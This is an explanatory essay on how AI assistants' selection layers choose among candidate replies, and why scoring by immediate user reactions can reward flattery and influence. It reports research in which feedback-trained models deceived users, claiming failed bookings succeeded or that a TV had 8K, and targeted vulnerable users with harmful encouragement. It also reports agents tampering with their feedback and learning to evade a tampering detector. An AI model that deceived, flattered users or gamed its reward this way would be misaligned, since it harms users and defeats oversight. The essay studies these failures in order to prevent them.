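# What an AI assistant's selection layer should select for, if not the user's immediate reaction

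## What does a selection layer do, and how can it reward influence over the user?

An AI assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. The model picks each piece partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer each time. Some products have the model write several replies to a message, then use software called a selection layer to score them and show the user only the one with the best score. The selection layer doesn't change the model itself.

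The selection target is the quality a selection layer's designers want it to select for, and the scorer is the model or rule that assigns the scores. Designers can rarely measure the target itself, so the scorer usually tracks a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. The cheapest proxy is the user's immediate reaction, such as a thumbs-up, a high star rating or another message. Companies with a chat product already collect these reactions in enormous numbers at almost no cost.

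A reply can get a good reaction because it is good or because it influences the reader, for example by flattering them or making them surer of something than the facts justify. A scorer that measures only the reaction cannot distinguish the two. People have therefore proposed other targets: what the user would endorse on reflection, accuracy, long-run wellbeing, or the approval of a judge outside the conversation. Others would keep the reaction score but select on it less strongly.

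### Best-of-n, step by step

The standard procedure is best-of-n:

1. The user sends a message $x$, and the model draws $n$ candidate replies $y_1, \ldots, y_n$, each independently of the others.
2. The scorer computes a number $r(x, y_i)$ for each candidate.
3. The layer sends the candidate with the highest number, $y^* = \arg\max_i r(x, y_i)$.

Best-of-n needs no extra training and works with almost any model, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which adds that a larger $n$ can make a flawed scorer do more damage. It uses more computing time, since sixteen candidates take sixteen times as much to write as one.

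*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines a scorer as a rule that gives every reply to a prompt a number, such that the preferable of any two replies has the higher number. If that condition holds, picking the highest-scoring reply is harmless. But a rule fitted to thumbs-ups ranks replies by their chance of getting a thumbs-up. Calling it a scorer under this definition assumes that the higher-ranked replies are preferable, which is the point in dispute.

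In an invented example, a user's friend is opening a restaurant and has asked them for money. The user asks the model whether to put their savings into it. The model generates four candidate replies, which the table ranks only by the immediate reaction they would probably get.

| Reply | What the user reads | Rank by immediate reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic | What a wonderful idea, your friend is lucky to have you, go for it | 1 |
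| Warm | How exciting; how long have you two known each other? Tell me more | 2 |
| Balanced | Figures on how new restaurants fare, for and against, then questions: what share of the savings, on what terms, and could you bear to lose it? | 3 |
| Discouraging | Only reasons against, all of them true, and no mention of anything in the restaurant's favour | 4 |

Most people who ask this question are hoping for a yes, so a scorer that counts thumbs-ups ranks the enthusiastic reply first. The warm reply comes next because it is pleasant and commits to nothing, followed by the balanced one, which leaves the user with work to do, and the discouraging one, which disappoints them. If the scorer counted further messages instead, the warm reply would probably move to the top, because it mostly invites the user to keep talking. Neither ranking depends on whether the investment is a good idea.

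### Selecting for engagement at Chai

Chai Research, whose app lets people talk with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters, ran such a layer on live users and published the results in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The team started with GPT-J 6B, a small open language model with six billion parameters that is now long out of date. They tuned it on novels, because ordinary dialogue data had made it bland, and then added a scorer to pick the best of four candidate replies (best-of-n).

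To build the main scorers, the company labelled 50 million partial conversations by what users did next, without any hand ratings. In one version, a reply counted as engaging if the user kept writing afterwards. In another, it counted as engaging unless the user pressed the button for a different reply. The scorer learned to predict the label from the reply and the conversation before it. In most of these tests, the scorer was a version of GPT-2, which is older and much smaller than the model that wrote the replies. The smallest scorer had 124 million parameters, about a fiftieth as many as that model.

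The company ran an A/B test, assigning users at random to the old system or the new one and comparing the two groups. The headline result was that conversations lengthened by up to 70% and retention, the share of new users still active on the thirtieth day, rose by more than 30%. Both figures are relative increases, and the largest gain in length in the paper's tables was about 51%. Drawing sixteen candidates instead of four lengthened conversations by about another 14%, but the company kept four because of cost and delay. One second of added waiting shortened conversations by 3%.

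In one thirty-day retention experiment, each cohort of new users got a different scorer, and a control group got none.

| What the scorer predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| User continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User does not ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The scorer that lengthened conversations the most was also the least effective at bringing people back. So even without considering what is good for users, two measures of engagement from the same people in the same month ranked the scorers differently. Star ratings were a worse signal. About 84% of the ratings on the platform were the maximum of four stars, and a scorer that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by 1.2%, with an error margin twice that size.

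The experiments show how much a selection layer can affect user behavior. A small model choosing among four replies, based on labels that no one deliberately provided, changed whether people opened the app a month later. This does not prove manipulation. Chai sells entertainment, and people may talk longer to a bot because it is better company. The experiments did not measure beliefs, mood, or anything else that could distinguish better company from manipulation.

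### Which conversations get the thumbs-up

Evidence closer to the worry comes from conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", which they divide into three kinds. The assistant may confirm false or unfounded beliefs (reality distortion). It may make moral judgements that the user would otherwise have made alone (value judgement distortion). Or it may take over decisions and words that ought to express the user's own values, such as a message to an estranged parent (action distortion). Claude Opus 4.5 graded each conversation for severity, and on a test set more than 95% of its grades fell within one level of a human's.

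Severe cases are rare. In a sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations from one week in December 2025, severe reality distortion potential, the most common of the three kinds, appeared in 0.076%. The finding relevant to selection comes from a separate sample of 563,612 interactions from October 2024 to November 2025 in which the user had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Overall, 79.8% of the clicks were positive. For all three kinds, the share was higher in conversations that the grader had flagged as moderate or severe.

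The researchers then looked at the smaller set of conversations in which something seemed to have gone wrong already, which they call actualized disempowerment. The thumbs-up rate was still above baseline where users had adopted a false belief, and often acted on it, but well below baseline where they had acted on the assistant's words or adopted its verdicts against their own values.

Part of this split comes from how the study detects harm. The markers for a misaligned action often include the user's own regret, in phrases like "it wasn't me", and someone who has just written that won't click thumbs-up. The low ratings are therefore weak evidence of how the much larger number of people who never came back to complain would have rated their conversations. The false-belief result does not have this problem, and it is more troubling. In the December sample, most users who had taken on a distorted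 picture of reality went on believing it. A person who has come to believe, with the assistant's agreement, that their neighbours are spying on them finds that conversation helpful. Their thumbs-up is sincere, and they give it because the influence worked, so collecting more ratings at the same moment would not correct the problem.

The users rated whole conversations, so their approval can't be tied to any single reply, and no one knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Users choose whether to rate, and those who do may not resemble the rest. The data also come from only one company's product. As Anthropic stressed in its summary of the study, these users mostly ask for the kind of reply they get, with requests such as "am I wrong?" and "write this for me". Perhaps people in that frame of mind rate generously whatever the reply.

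The share of positive ratings rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, and the share of flagged conversations also rose, mostly after May 2025. Flagged conversations therefore come disproportionately from months with a higher share of positive ratings, so comparing them with a baseline for the whole period will exaggerate the gap somewhat. But the researchers found the same pattern in every subject area.

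Anyone who fits a scorer to these thumbs-ups trains it on data in which confirming a user's suspicions correlates with approval. However, none of these conversations came from an experiment on a selection layer fitted to thumbs-ups. The study does include a best-of-n experiment with a preference model as the scorer, but there was little change in either direction.

### A preference without a preferrer

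A selection layer has no desire to make the user believe anything. It does not plan, it has no memory of the user beyond the conversation it scores, and in step three it only compares $n$ numbers. The word "manipulation" can therefore sound out of place.

Suppose a selection layer picks the candidate reply with the highest score $q + m$, where $q$ is the part of the user's reaction due to the quality of the advice and $m$ is the part due to the reply's effect on the user's beliefs, mood or wants. Between two replies with equal $q$, the layer picks the one with the larger $m$, and it picks a reply with lower $q$ whenever its $m$ is large enough to make up the difference. Over millions of messages, the replies that users receive therefore have a higher average $m$ than the replies the model wrote. This rewards influence, because a reply can score higher by changing the user without giving better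 advice. It requires only that $m$ varies among the candidates and that the scorer cannot subtract it.

A selection layer can only send replies that the model writes. If the model writes unfounded encouragement about the restaurant in one reply out of twenty, a draw of four will include at least one such reply about 19% of the time. This limits the harm selection can do, which is the best argument for selection over training. It also limits the benefit, because even a perfect scorer can't send a balanced reply when none of the four candidates is balanced.

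The ceiling holds only while the model stays the same. *RewardBench 2* (2025) stresses that best-of-n leaves the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) unchanged, unlike rejection sampling, in which developers rank a model's outputs with a scorer and train on the high-ranked ones. A company that logs the winning replies from its selection layer and later fine-tunes on them is doing rejection sampling, perhaps without having decided to. The next model then writes more replies like the winners even before selection, and the layer picks the extreme ones from this shifted pool. Irvine and colleagues described something like this as their next step, a "data fly-wheel" in which the latest user conversations would alternately retrain the chatbot and the scorer.

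In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested a more extreme form of optimizing for users' reactions. They trained a model directly on user feedback instead of using a selection layer, and other language models simulated the users. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its makers had already trained to be safe and which behaved almost entirely well at the start. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, and the researchers trained it towards the conversations that got a thumbs-up and away from those that got a thumbs-down. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging drug use when users wanted to hear that, and telling other users that a booking had gone through when the booking tool had returned an error.

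In another run, only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify these users from cues in their background and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else proper advice.

Simulated users are cruder than real ones, and some of the scenarios are unrealistic. But the training method sampled replies at random and reinforced whichever got a better reaction, with no special means of finding bad behaviour. Best-of-n chooses from the same ordinary variation in a model's replies, so a model that looks harmless on average can still vary enough for a reaction score to select harmful replies.

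### Three questions for any selection target

Replacing the immediate reaction with another target may remove the reward for influence, or it may move the weakness elsewhere. Three questions help determine which.

- **The influence question.** Does the score rise when the reply changes the user but the advice is no better?
- **The substitute question.** Whose judgement, or which measurement, does the score depend on instead, and can replies move that?
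- **The fitting question.** Did the designers fit the scorer on people whom earlier replies had already influenced?

All useful advice influences the person who takes it, so a selection layer should not penalise every kind of influence. If the balanced reply tells the user how often new restaurants close, and the user then decides to invest a tenth of their savings instead of all of it, the reply has influenced a large decision. That influence is acceptable because the reply gave the user true, relevant information and the user weighed it. The enthusiastic reply changes the user's confidence without giving any information, and the warm reply changes how attached they feel to the conversation.

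The discouraging reply is a harder case. Every sentence in it is true and relevant, but it leaves out half of the facts, so the user will end up more pessimistic than the full set would make them. It is therefore not enough for each sentence to be true. A workable rule is that influence is acceptable to the extent that it comes from relevant true information and would persist if the user learned the rest of the relevant facts. A score should not reward any other influence.

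Two theoretical papers by DeepMind researchers and their collaborators show what it would take to build a score that passes the influence question. Both are about reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and reward, not about reranking.

#### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) opens with a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are and learns to maximise the reported satisfaction. It may learn to make the user easier to satisfy, for example by getting them into the habit of giving high ratings. The proposed remedy separates the action the agent takes from the action it gets feedback on. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from the same distribution. It carries out one, $a$, and asks for approval of the other, $k$, learning only from that approval.

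Suppose carrying out $a$ distorts the feedback by some amount $c(a)$, and write $\delta(k)$ for the supervisor's honest approval of $k$. An ordinary learner asks about the action it took, so it sees $\delta(a) + c(a)$ and drifts towards actions with a large $c$. The decoupled learner sees $\delta(k) + c(a)$. Its average update, for a policy $\pi$ that gives each action a probability, is

$$\mathbb{E}[(\delta(k) + c(a))\,\nabla \log \pi(k)] = \mathbb{E}[\delta(k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k)] + \mathbb{E}[c(a)]\cdot\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi(k)].$$

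The second term splits into a product because $a$ and $k$ are independent. Its last factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions always add up to one. The distortion therefore adds noise to the learning but doesn't push it in any direction on average.

They tested this in a simulated 3D room where an agent collects apples and its feedback is stored in the positions of blocks it can push. A standard reinforcement learner tampered with the blocks in 78% of episodes and collected almost no apples. An agent trained on approval of its own actions tampered in 18% of episodes. The decoupled version of that agent tampered in 6%, the same rate as an agent whose feedback could not be tampered with. Each figure is an average over two training runs.

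The proof assumes that the distortion is the same whatever the agent asks about. In the restaurant case, this assumption holds if a reply puts the user in a good mood, so that they would rate *any* reply a point higher. It fails if the enthusiastic reply persuades the user that the restaurant is a sure thing, because the user will then think better of enthusiastic replies in particular and worse of cautious ones. Uesato and colleagues call actions like this "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise the feedback specifically for queries about the same action. They suspect the method may still work if such actions are rare enough, but they do not prove it, and for an assistant that gives advice, such actions are close to being the main case.

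A second difficulty in applying the idea to conversation is that someone has to read a reply to judge it, and a reply affects people by being read. By contrast, a supervisor can judge "push the block" from a description, without anyone pushing it. A company could send the user one candidate reply and ask them to rate another, but the user would then have read both.

#### Path-specific objectives

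Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a more general method that includes decoupled approval as a special case. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. Their recurring example is a person's preferences: "Imagine the unenviable task of writing down which user-preferences are desirable!" They avoid that task by removing the agent's incentive to influence the delicate part. The agent still maximises its reward, but the calculation counts only the effects of its actions that do not run through the delicate state.

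In practice this means computing the reward of an action $a$ as though the delicate state $Z$ had developed as it would have under a neutral default action $\bar a$. The ordinary score is $U(a, Z_a)$, and the path-specific score is $U(a, Z_{\bar a})$. In the example of the four replies, the delicate state is the user's mood and wants, so the scorer estimates how this user would rate the enthusiastic reply if they were in the frame of mind that a plain, neutral answer would have left them in. The score then excludes any increase that comes from the reply having cheered them up.

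In the paper's toy example, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, next to a river. A standard agent pushes the person in and collects 10. The path-specific agent computes its reward as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains it nothing and it takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short path, because it can use a change in the delicate state but has no incentive to cause one.

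The larger experiment is closer to a selection layer than the apple-collecting one. Farquhar and colleagues simulated a population of news recommenders that earned a reward for each click, with users who grew fonder of whatever they were shown. Every so often, the best-scoring recommenders replaced the worst. The researchers changed the score used for this selection so that it ignored gains from shifting users' preferences. Users' tastes then drifted less than under the ordinary score, and the recommenders predicted clicks about as accurately.

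But users' tastes still drifted. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because users came to like anything they saw more than they had before. A system with no incentive to influence people can still influence them, so removing the incentive makes it safe only where undirected side effects are mild. Farquhar and colleagues call this mildness stability, and they regard proving it as an open problem. The enthusiastic reply can still get the highest path-specific score for an innocent reason, such as being short, and the user may still empty the savings account.

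For advice, the designer must also decide what to include in the delicate part. If it includes the user's beliefs, the balanced reply loses its credit too, because informing people changes what they believe. If it leaves them out, the enthusiastic reply gets credit for the user's new confidence. The influence question requires separating beliefs changed by relevant true information from beliefs changed by something else. The mathematics works for any division the designer chooses, so it doesn't determine which one to use.

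#### The other two questions

The substitute question is needed because a score has to come from somewhere. Uesato and colleagues also tried the obvious alternative to decoupling. They trained a tampering detector, checked that it fired on 98% of the episodes of an agent it had not been trained on, and subtracted a penalty whenever it fired. The new agent learned to shift the blocks a little at a time, which the detector often missed, and ended up tampering in 84% of episodes, slightly more than with no detector. The score now depended on the detector's output, which the agent could influence. A selection layer adapts far less than an agent in training, since it only picks among the replies it has, but it will still pick the one that gets past the detector.

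A selection layer can reward influence over the user through the data its scorer is fitted on. Each label came from someone who had already read the reply and the conversation before it, so the label reflects any influence the text had on them. This is easy to overlook because the scorer runs before the user has read any candidate, so no candidate can sway the person whose reaction it is predicting. If a scorer were trained on Claude's feedback data, some of the clicks would come from users who had taken on a false belief and rated the conversation well. Their approval would help choose the reply for the next user who asks about the neighbours, who may so far be only mildly curious.

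## Can a system predict what the user would endorse on reflection?

A user who follows an assistant's advice to put their savings into a friend's restaurant may rate that advice five stars the same evening and one star two years later, after the restaurant has closed. The later rating is the better guide to the quality of the advice. The selection layer could therefore still rely on the user's judgement but select for reflective endorsement, the approval the user would give after learning the outcome and thinking it over.

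The selection layer has to choose a response within a second or two, before the advice has had an outcome or the user has reflected on it, so it can only use a prediction. Researchers have tried to make these predictions by simulating what follows from the advice, interviewing users about their standards, and ranking by what people say they want instead of what they click.

### Rating the simulated outcome

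*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, worked out the simulation idea in the most detail. Its main setting is an online shop where a customer wants, for example, the cheapest television with 8K resolution. A chatbot can see a table of what three sets offer, but the customer can't and has to ask. In one transcript, a chatbot trained on immediate feedback recommends a $1,010 set and claims that it has 8K resolution, though the table doesn't specify that set's resolution. The customer buys it.

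The customer's rating at that moment is an estimate of what Liang and colleagues call foresight value. Write $z$ for the customer's state of mind when the conversation ends, $s$ for the state of the world, and $EU(s,z)$ for the utility the customer can expect if the world is in state $s$ and they act as a person in state $z$ would. The foresight value is

$$\overrightarrow{V}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\,[EU(s,z)],$$

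where $b(\cdot \mid z)$ is what the customer believes about the world after the chat. The hindsight value is

$$\overleftarrow{V}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W(\cdot \mid z^W)}\,[EU(s,z)],$$

where $P^W$ comes from a world model, a separate predictor of how things turn out, and $z^W$ is the information that predictor has.

The formulas differ only in where $s$ comes from. A chatbot can raise the foresight value by changing $b$. If it persuades the customer that the cheap set has 8K, the customer looks forward to 8K. To prevent this, $z^W$ must leave out the conversation, so if the world model is a language model, the dialogue must stay out of its prompt. If the prompt contained the claim about the cheap set, the world model would probably predict a delighted customer watching in 8K, and the lie would still raise the value. Without the claim, the world model bases its prediction on only the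 set and the purchase. The prediction may still be wrong, but the claims in the reply can't bias it toward a higher value.

The reply can still earn credit honestly, because $z$ stays inside $EU$. What the chatbot tells the customer affects what they buy, which affects how things turn out.

When Liang and colleagues ran the procedure, the evaluator who gave the final rating saw the conversation as well as the simulated outcome, so a charming reply may still have been rated slightly higher for its charm.

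These experiments tested training, not a selection layer. The large language model Llama-3.1-70B simulated the customer, the world and the judge, and generated 10,000 training comparisons for each task. The researchers used these to train two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, both long out of date. True utility was 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if the item lacked the required feature, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid. In one run with Llama-2-7B, training on immediate feedback brought satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. Training on hindsight feedback gave a satisfaction of 0.41 and a true utility of 0.18.

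Simulated customers are built in ways that make them easy to please or displease, so the human study matters more. The researchers recruited 200 people online and gave half of them a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained on immediate feedback and the other half one trained on hindsight feedback. Each participant received a requirement, questioned the chatbot, bought something or left, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the item. The researchers counted a return as regret.

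| Measure | Ordinary feedback training | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the chat | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company sees only the end-of-chat ratings in the top row. Those ratings are nearly tied, but they slightly favor the chatbot whose customers mostly wanted their money back.

Participants did little reflecting, however. They didn't choose the requirement, spent no money of their own, and finished in about five minutes. Hindsight meant learning one fact about a product. They didn't have to ask whether they were right to want an 8K television, and that kind of question is most of the difficulty in the case of a friend's restaurant.

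### Turning it into a selection layer

The study compared two trained models, so it doesn't show how much a selection layer would gain from reranking on simulated hindsight. Its finding about labels does carry over. Ratings that people give after learning the outcome distinguish honest advice from dishonest advice, while ratings given at the end of the chat barely do.

1. The model writes $n$ candidate replies.
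2. For each candidate, a simulated user reads the conversation and the reply and chooses from a short list of actions. In the restaurant case: invest everything, invest a tenth, invest nothing. Liang and colleagues had their simulated shopper reason first and then took the probabilities of the options directly from the language model, so one call per candidate is enough.
3. For each action, the world model receives the user's circumstances and the action, and generates $m$ possible futures. It receives no candidate reply, and nothing the assistant wrote earlier in the conversation either, since earlier replies can carry false claims just as well.
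4. An evaluator in the role of the user rates each future, without seeing the reply. This closes the gap for charm.
5. The layer averages the ratings for each action $a$ into a value $\bar V(a)$ and gives candidate $y_i$ the score

$$r(x, y_i) = \sum_a \Pr(a \mid x, y_i)\,\bar V(a).$$

Simulating futures for each action, rather than for each reply, takes much less computation because all the candidate replies share the same simulations. But a reply is then scored only on what it leads the user to do, so two replies that lead to the same choice get the same score, even if one is kinder or clearer.

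Scoring $n$ candidates, with $k$ actions and $m$ futures per action, takes $n + 2km$ model calls. With four candidates, three actions and ten futures each, that makes 64. As a rough estimate, suppose a candidate reply takes 400 tokens (the word-pieces in which models read and write), a simulated decision 200, a future 300 and a rating 50. Scoring then takes about 11,300 tokens, seven times the 1,600 used to write the candidates. The calls within a step can run in parallel, but the steps must run in sequence, and Chai's users wrote less when a reply came just a second later. The simulator is also usually the bigger model. Llama-3.1-70B ran on four graphics processors, while the shop chatbot ran on one.

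Selection by simulated outcome already works at reply time with fairly little computation, and it may not need ten futures per action. *Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small world model, with four billion parameters, trained to predict up to four groups of likely responses to each candidate action, with the probability and expected outcome of each group, in a single output. At run time, another model proposes up to four actions, receives the predictions and picks an action. In a simulated marketplace, customers' agents achieved an average utility of 180 without lookahead, 256 when the system sampled thirty continuations for each candidate, and 273 with the single prediction.

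But those agents choose whatever serves their own side, and in the same marketplace the sellers' agents used the predictions to bring in more revenue. A company that aimed the same software at its users' reactions would find the flattering reply more efficiently than any thumbs-up scorer does. Lookahead alone doesn't protect users; the protection in hindsight simulation comes from what the score measures and what the world model has no access to. Looking further ahead also takes more compute. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models that work in text, describes shallow simulation as needing little compute but being short-sighted, while the compute needed for deep search grows exponentially. That makes it harder to simulate the outcome of opening a restaurant, which can take years to disappoint, than of buying a television, which can disappoint on the first evening.

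Running the simulations beforehand on logged conversations and fitting a small scorer to the results would reduce the computation per reply to one scorer call per candidate. Liang and colleagues did something close to this in part of their training, where a fitted reward model replaced the judge. But the fitted scorer reads the reply, including the claim that the cheap set has 8K, which the world model had no access to. The scorer has only learned how replies that led to good outcomes tend to look, so a false reply that resembles them will score well.

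### The four replies, in hindsight

The restaurant question shows how the score works. The numbers below are invented. Suppose the evaluator's average rating is 2.0 for futures in which the user invests everything, 3.5 for those in which the user invests a tenth (the friend is grateful and the savings survive), and 3.2 for those in which the user invests nothing.

| Reply | Invests everything | Invests a tenth | Invests nothing | Score | Rank |
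|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 10% | 50% | 40% | 3.23 | 1 |
| Discouraging | 10% | 10% | 80% | 3.11 | 2 |
| Warm | 30% | 30% | 40% | 2.93 | 3 |
| Enthusiastic | 50% | 30% | 20% | 2.69 | 4 |

The enthusiastic reply drops from first place to last, as one would hope. The balanced reply beats the discouraging one by very little, and only because a small stake scores higher than no stake in the simulated futures. The layer does not separately penalize the discouraging reply for leaving out half the facts.

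### Interviewing the user about their standards

Instead of guessing what a person wants by simulating them, a company could ask them, but people often haven't worked out their standards in advance. Blair, Larson and Law (2025) designed a system for this problem in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*. It asks people to criticise examples, discusses the criticisms with them, and gives the transcript to a language model that acts as the scorer. They call this a verbal reward model.

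In the first of the paper's two studies, 21 people defined "respectful" behaviour for a software agent that picks apples on a small grid, where each of four agents owns an orchard. The system grouped recorded episodes into clusters and showed each participant a typical one from each cluster, and the participant explained what was respectful or not. A language model (GPT-3.5, now very old) then proposed features the participant seemed to be judging by, along with others they might have overlooked, and the participant responded. Next, the participant judged the episode with the highest uncertainty, measured as $1 - |p_1 - p_0|$, where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities the model gave to "respectful" and "disrespectful". The second study used the same method with nine people and dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit someone.

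Participants then labelled 50 new scenarios themselves, and the researchers checked the scorer against a set of these labels. The comparison system used examples and explanations but no reflective dialogue.

| | With reflective dialogue | Without | Length of dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect (21 people) | 68% | 59% | 16 minutes |
| Self-driving car (9 people) | 65% | 53% | 18 minutes |

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the dialogue helps, but its predictions are still far from reliable. In the car study, a small neural network trained on 30 of a participant's own labels reached 79%, well above the dialogue's accuracy. In the respect study, the same kind of network reached only 59%, and one trained on everyone's labels did no better than chance because people meant such different things by "respect". Reflective dialogue seems worth the fifteen minutes it takes when people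 disagree and few labels are available.

The benchmark's participants labelled the test scenarios after the dialogue, though, and several had changed their definition of respect because of features the system suggested. Blair and colleagues count this as reflection, and often it may be. But the scorer and the participants could agree partly because the dialogue moved the participants towards the scorer. Kanwal and Tran (2026) write in *Constructive Alignment* that elicitation "is itself an intervention in preference formation".

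As a selection layer, a verbal reward model would need only one call per candidate after the interview, with the transcript in the prompt. It does well at resisting influence from the reply being scored, because the user set the standard before that reply existed. The weak point is the language model that reads the transcript. If a user has explained that they value frankness, a candidate that opens with "I'll be frank with you" and then recommends investing everything has a decent chance of fooling it. The scores will also depend heavily on the user. Someone who asked for protection from their own rashness with money may get the discouraging reply, while someone who asked for encouragement may get the enthusiastic one, under a rule they would have approved of when they made it.

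Users might at least be able to catch errors in what a system infers about them. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a system that puts a preference model's inferences into plain sentences, which people can affirm or remove. The paper's experiments involved 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on movies.

### What people say they want and what they click

Social media companies have had this problem for much longer than chatbot companies, and researchers have a model of why clicks mislead. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) opens with a party guest who empties a bowl of crisps. The guest may want a refill, or may hope the host will put the bowl somewhere else. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably be right.

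In their model a user consumes items one at a time and consists of two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and with probability $p$ moves on to the next item regardless. System 2 is the thoughtful one, and the model takes its preferences to be the user's actual preferences. System 2 gets an average value $\bar v$ from each item while it is interested, stays interested after each item with probability $q$, and gives up $W$ per item in time it could have spent elsewhere. A session therefore has two phases. While System 2 is interested, which lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average, each item yields $\bar v - W$. After that System 1 keeps the user there for another $p/(1-p)$ items on average, each of which costs $W$ and gives nothing back. Utility $S$ and session length $T$ come out as

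$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p},$$

and if the first is negative, System 2 decides not to visit at all.

In this example, $\bar v = 2$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.8$, and the company varies only $p$, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness.

| $p$ | Average session length | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
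| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (user quits) | 0 |

The sessions get longer until the user deletes the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness ($p$) varies, the setting with the longest sessions leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero. The company in their model wants users to be happy and treats session length as a measure of happiness. That would work if it were varying $q$, since a longer-lasting interest raises both session length and happiness, but the company can't tell from session length alone whether $q$ or $p$ has gone up.

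A selection layer that scores replies by whether the user writes again has the same problem. The warm reply about the restaurant can keep the user writing, as crisps keep people eating, even if they wouldn't endorse it on reflection. In the model, System 2 decides whether to open the app, so coming back is better evidence of what the user would endorse than staying on. This fits Chai's retention experiment, in which the scorer that lengthened conversations the most brought the fewest people back, though other explanations fit it too.

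If users' behaviour is misleading, the alternative is to ask them what they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, surveyed 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They mixed the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person with the ten most recent from accounts the person followed, then asked about every tweet, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it. On that question, the engagement ranking did slightly better than the chronological one overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but worse on political tweets (by 0.18). Its tweets also expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility to the other political side (0.24).

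The researchers then built what was effectively a small selection layer, without changing any model. They reranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's own answers (yes, indifferent, no) and kept the top ten. The new feed was happier, less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed. But it was less partisan almost entirely because the reranking dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents, and less hostile because it dropped attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents stayed about as common as before.

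That is worrying for anyone who hopes that what people say they want is wiser than what they click. Some caution is warranted, since half of the twenty tweets came from the engagement ranking, and a polite post from the other side may not have been available. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, most of the problem went away. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for young adults, whose curated news feeds differed from an engagement-maximising feed even more than random feeds did, yet contained about as many opposing views.

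The tweet study has a more basic limitation as evidence about reflection. People answered the question right after reading the tweet, so those it had made furious at the other party could still be angry when they answered. Their stated preferences may therefore differ from what they would endorse after reflecting.

Newer studies question people before ranking their feeds, and do so more carefully. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 400 people first described the feed they would like on the social network Bluesky. A language model then interviewed some of them about the feed's purpose, which topics belonged in it, and which kinds of post would help or annoy them. A language model filtered and ranked real posts by the resulting description. Of the people interviewed, 48% preferred the new feed to the one built from their first description, and 29% preferred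 the old one. A group that got similar instructions but no interviewer split about evenly. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reranked people's own Twitter feeds by values they had reported in a survey, then tested whether 141 participants could recognise which feed expressed which value.

These systems rerank posts by considered preference, but other people wrote those posts for other reasons. A chat model writes each reply to answer a particular user's question, and it can infer what that user hopes to hear. Popowski and colleagues also had to measure success by asking people which feed they liked.

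### Where the prediction goes wrong

A world model that isn't shown the reply can still be wrong about restaurants. Suppose it overestimates how well they do, so that futures in which the user invests everything score an average of 4.0 instead of 2.0. The scores in the restaurant example become 3.69 for the enthusiastic reply, 3.53 for the warm one, 3.43 for the balanced one and 3.31 for the discouraging one, which is the same order the thumbs-up scorer gave. No reply has swayed anybody's judgement, but the layer now picks whichever reply pushes users hardest towards the action that the simulator overrates. And if the same language model writes the replies and simulates the futures, both will be too optimistic about friends' restaurants.

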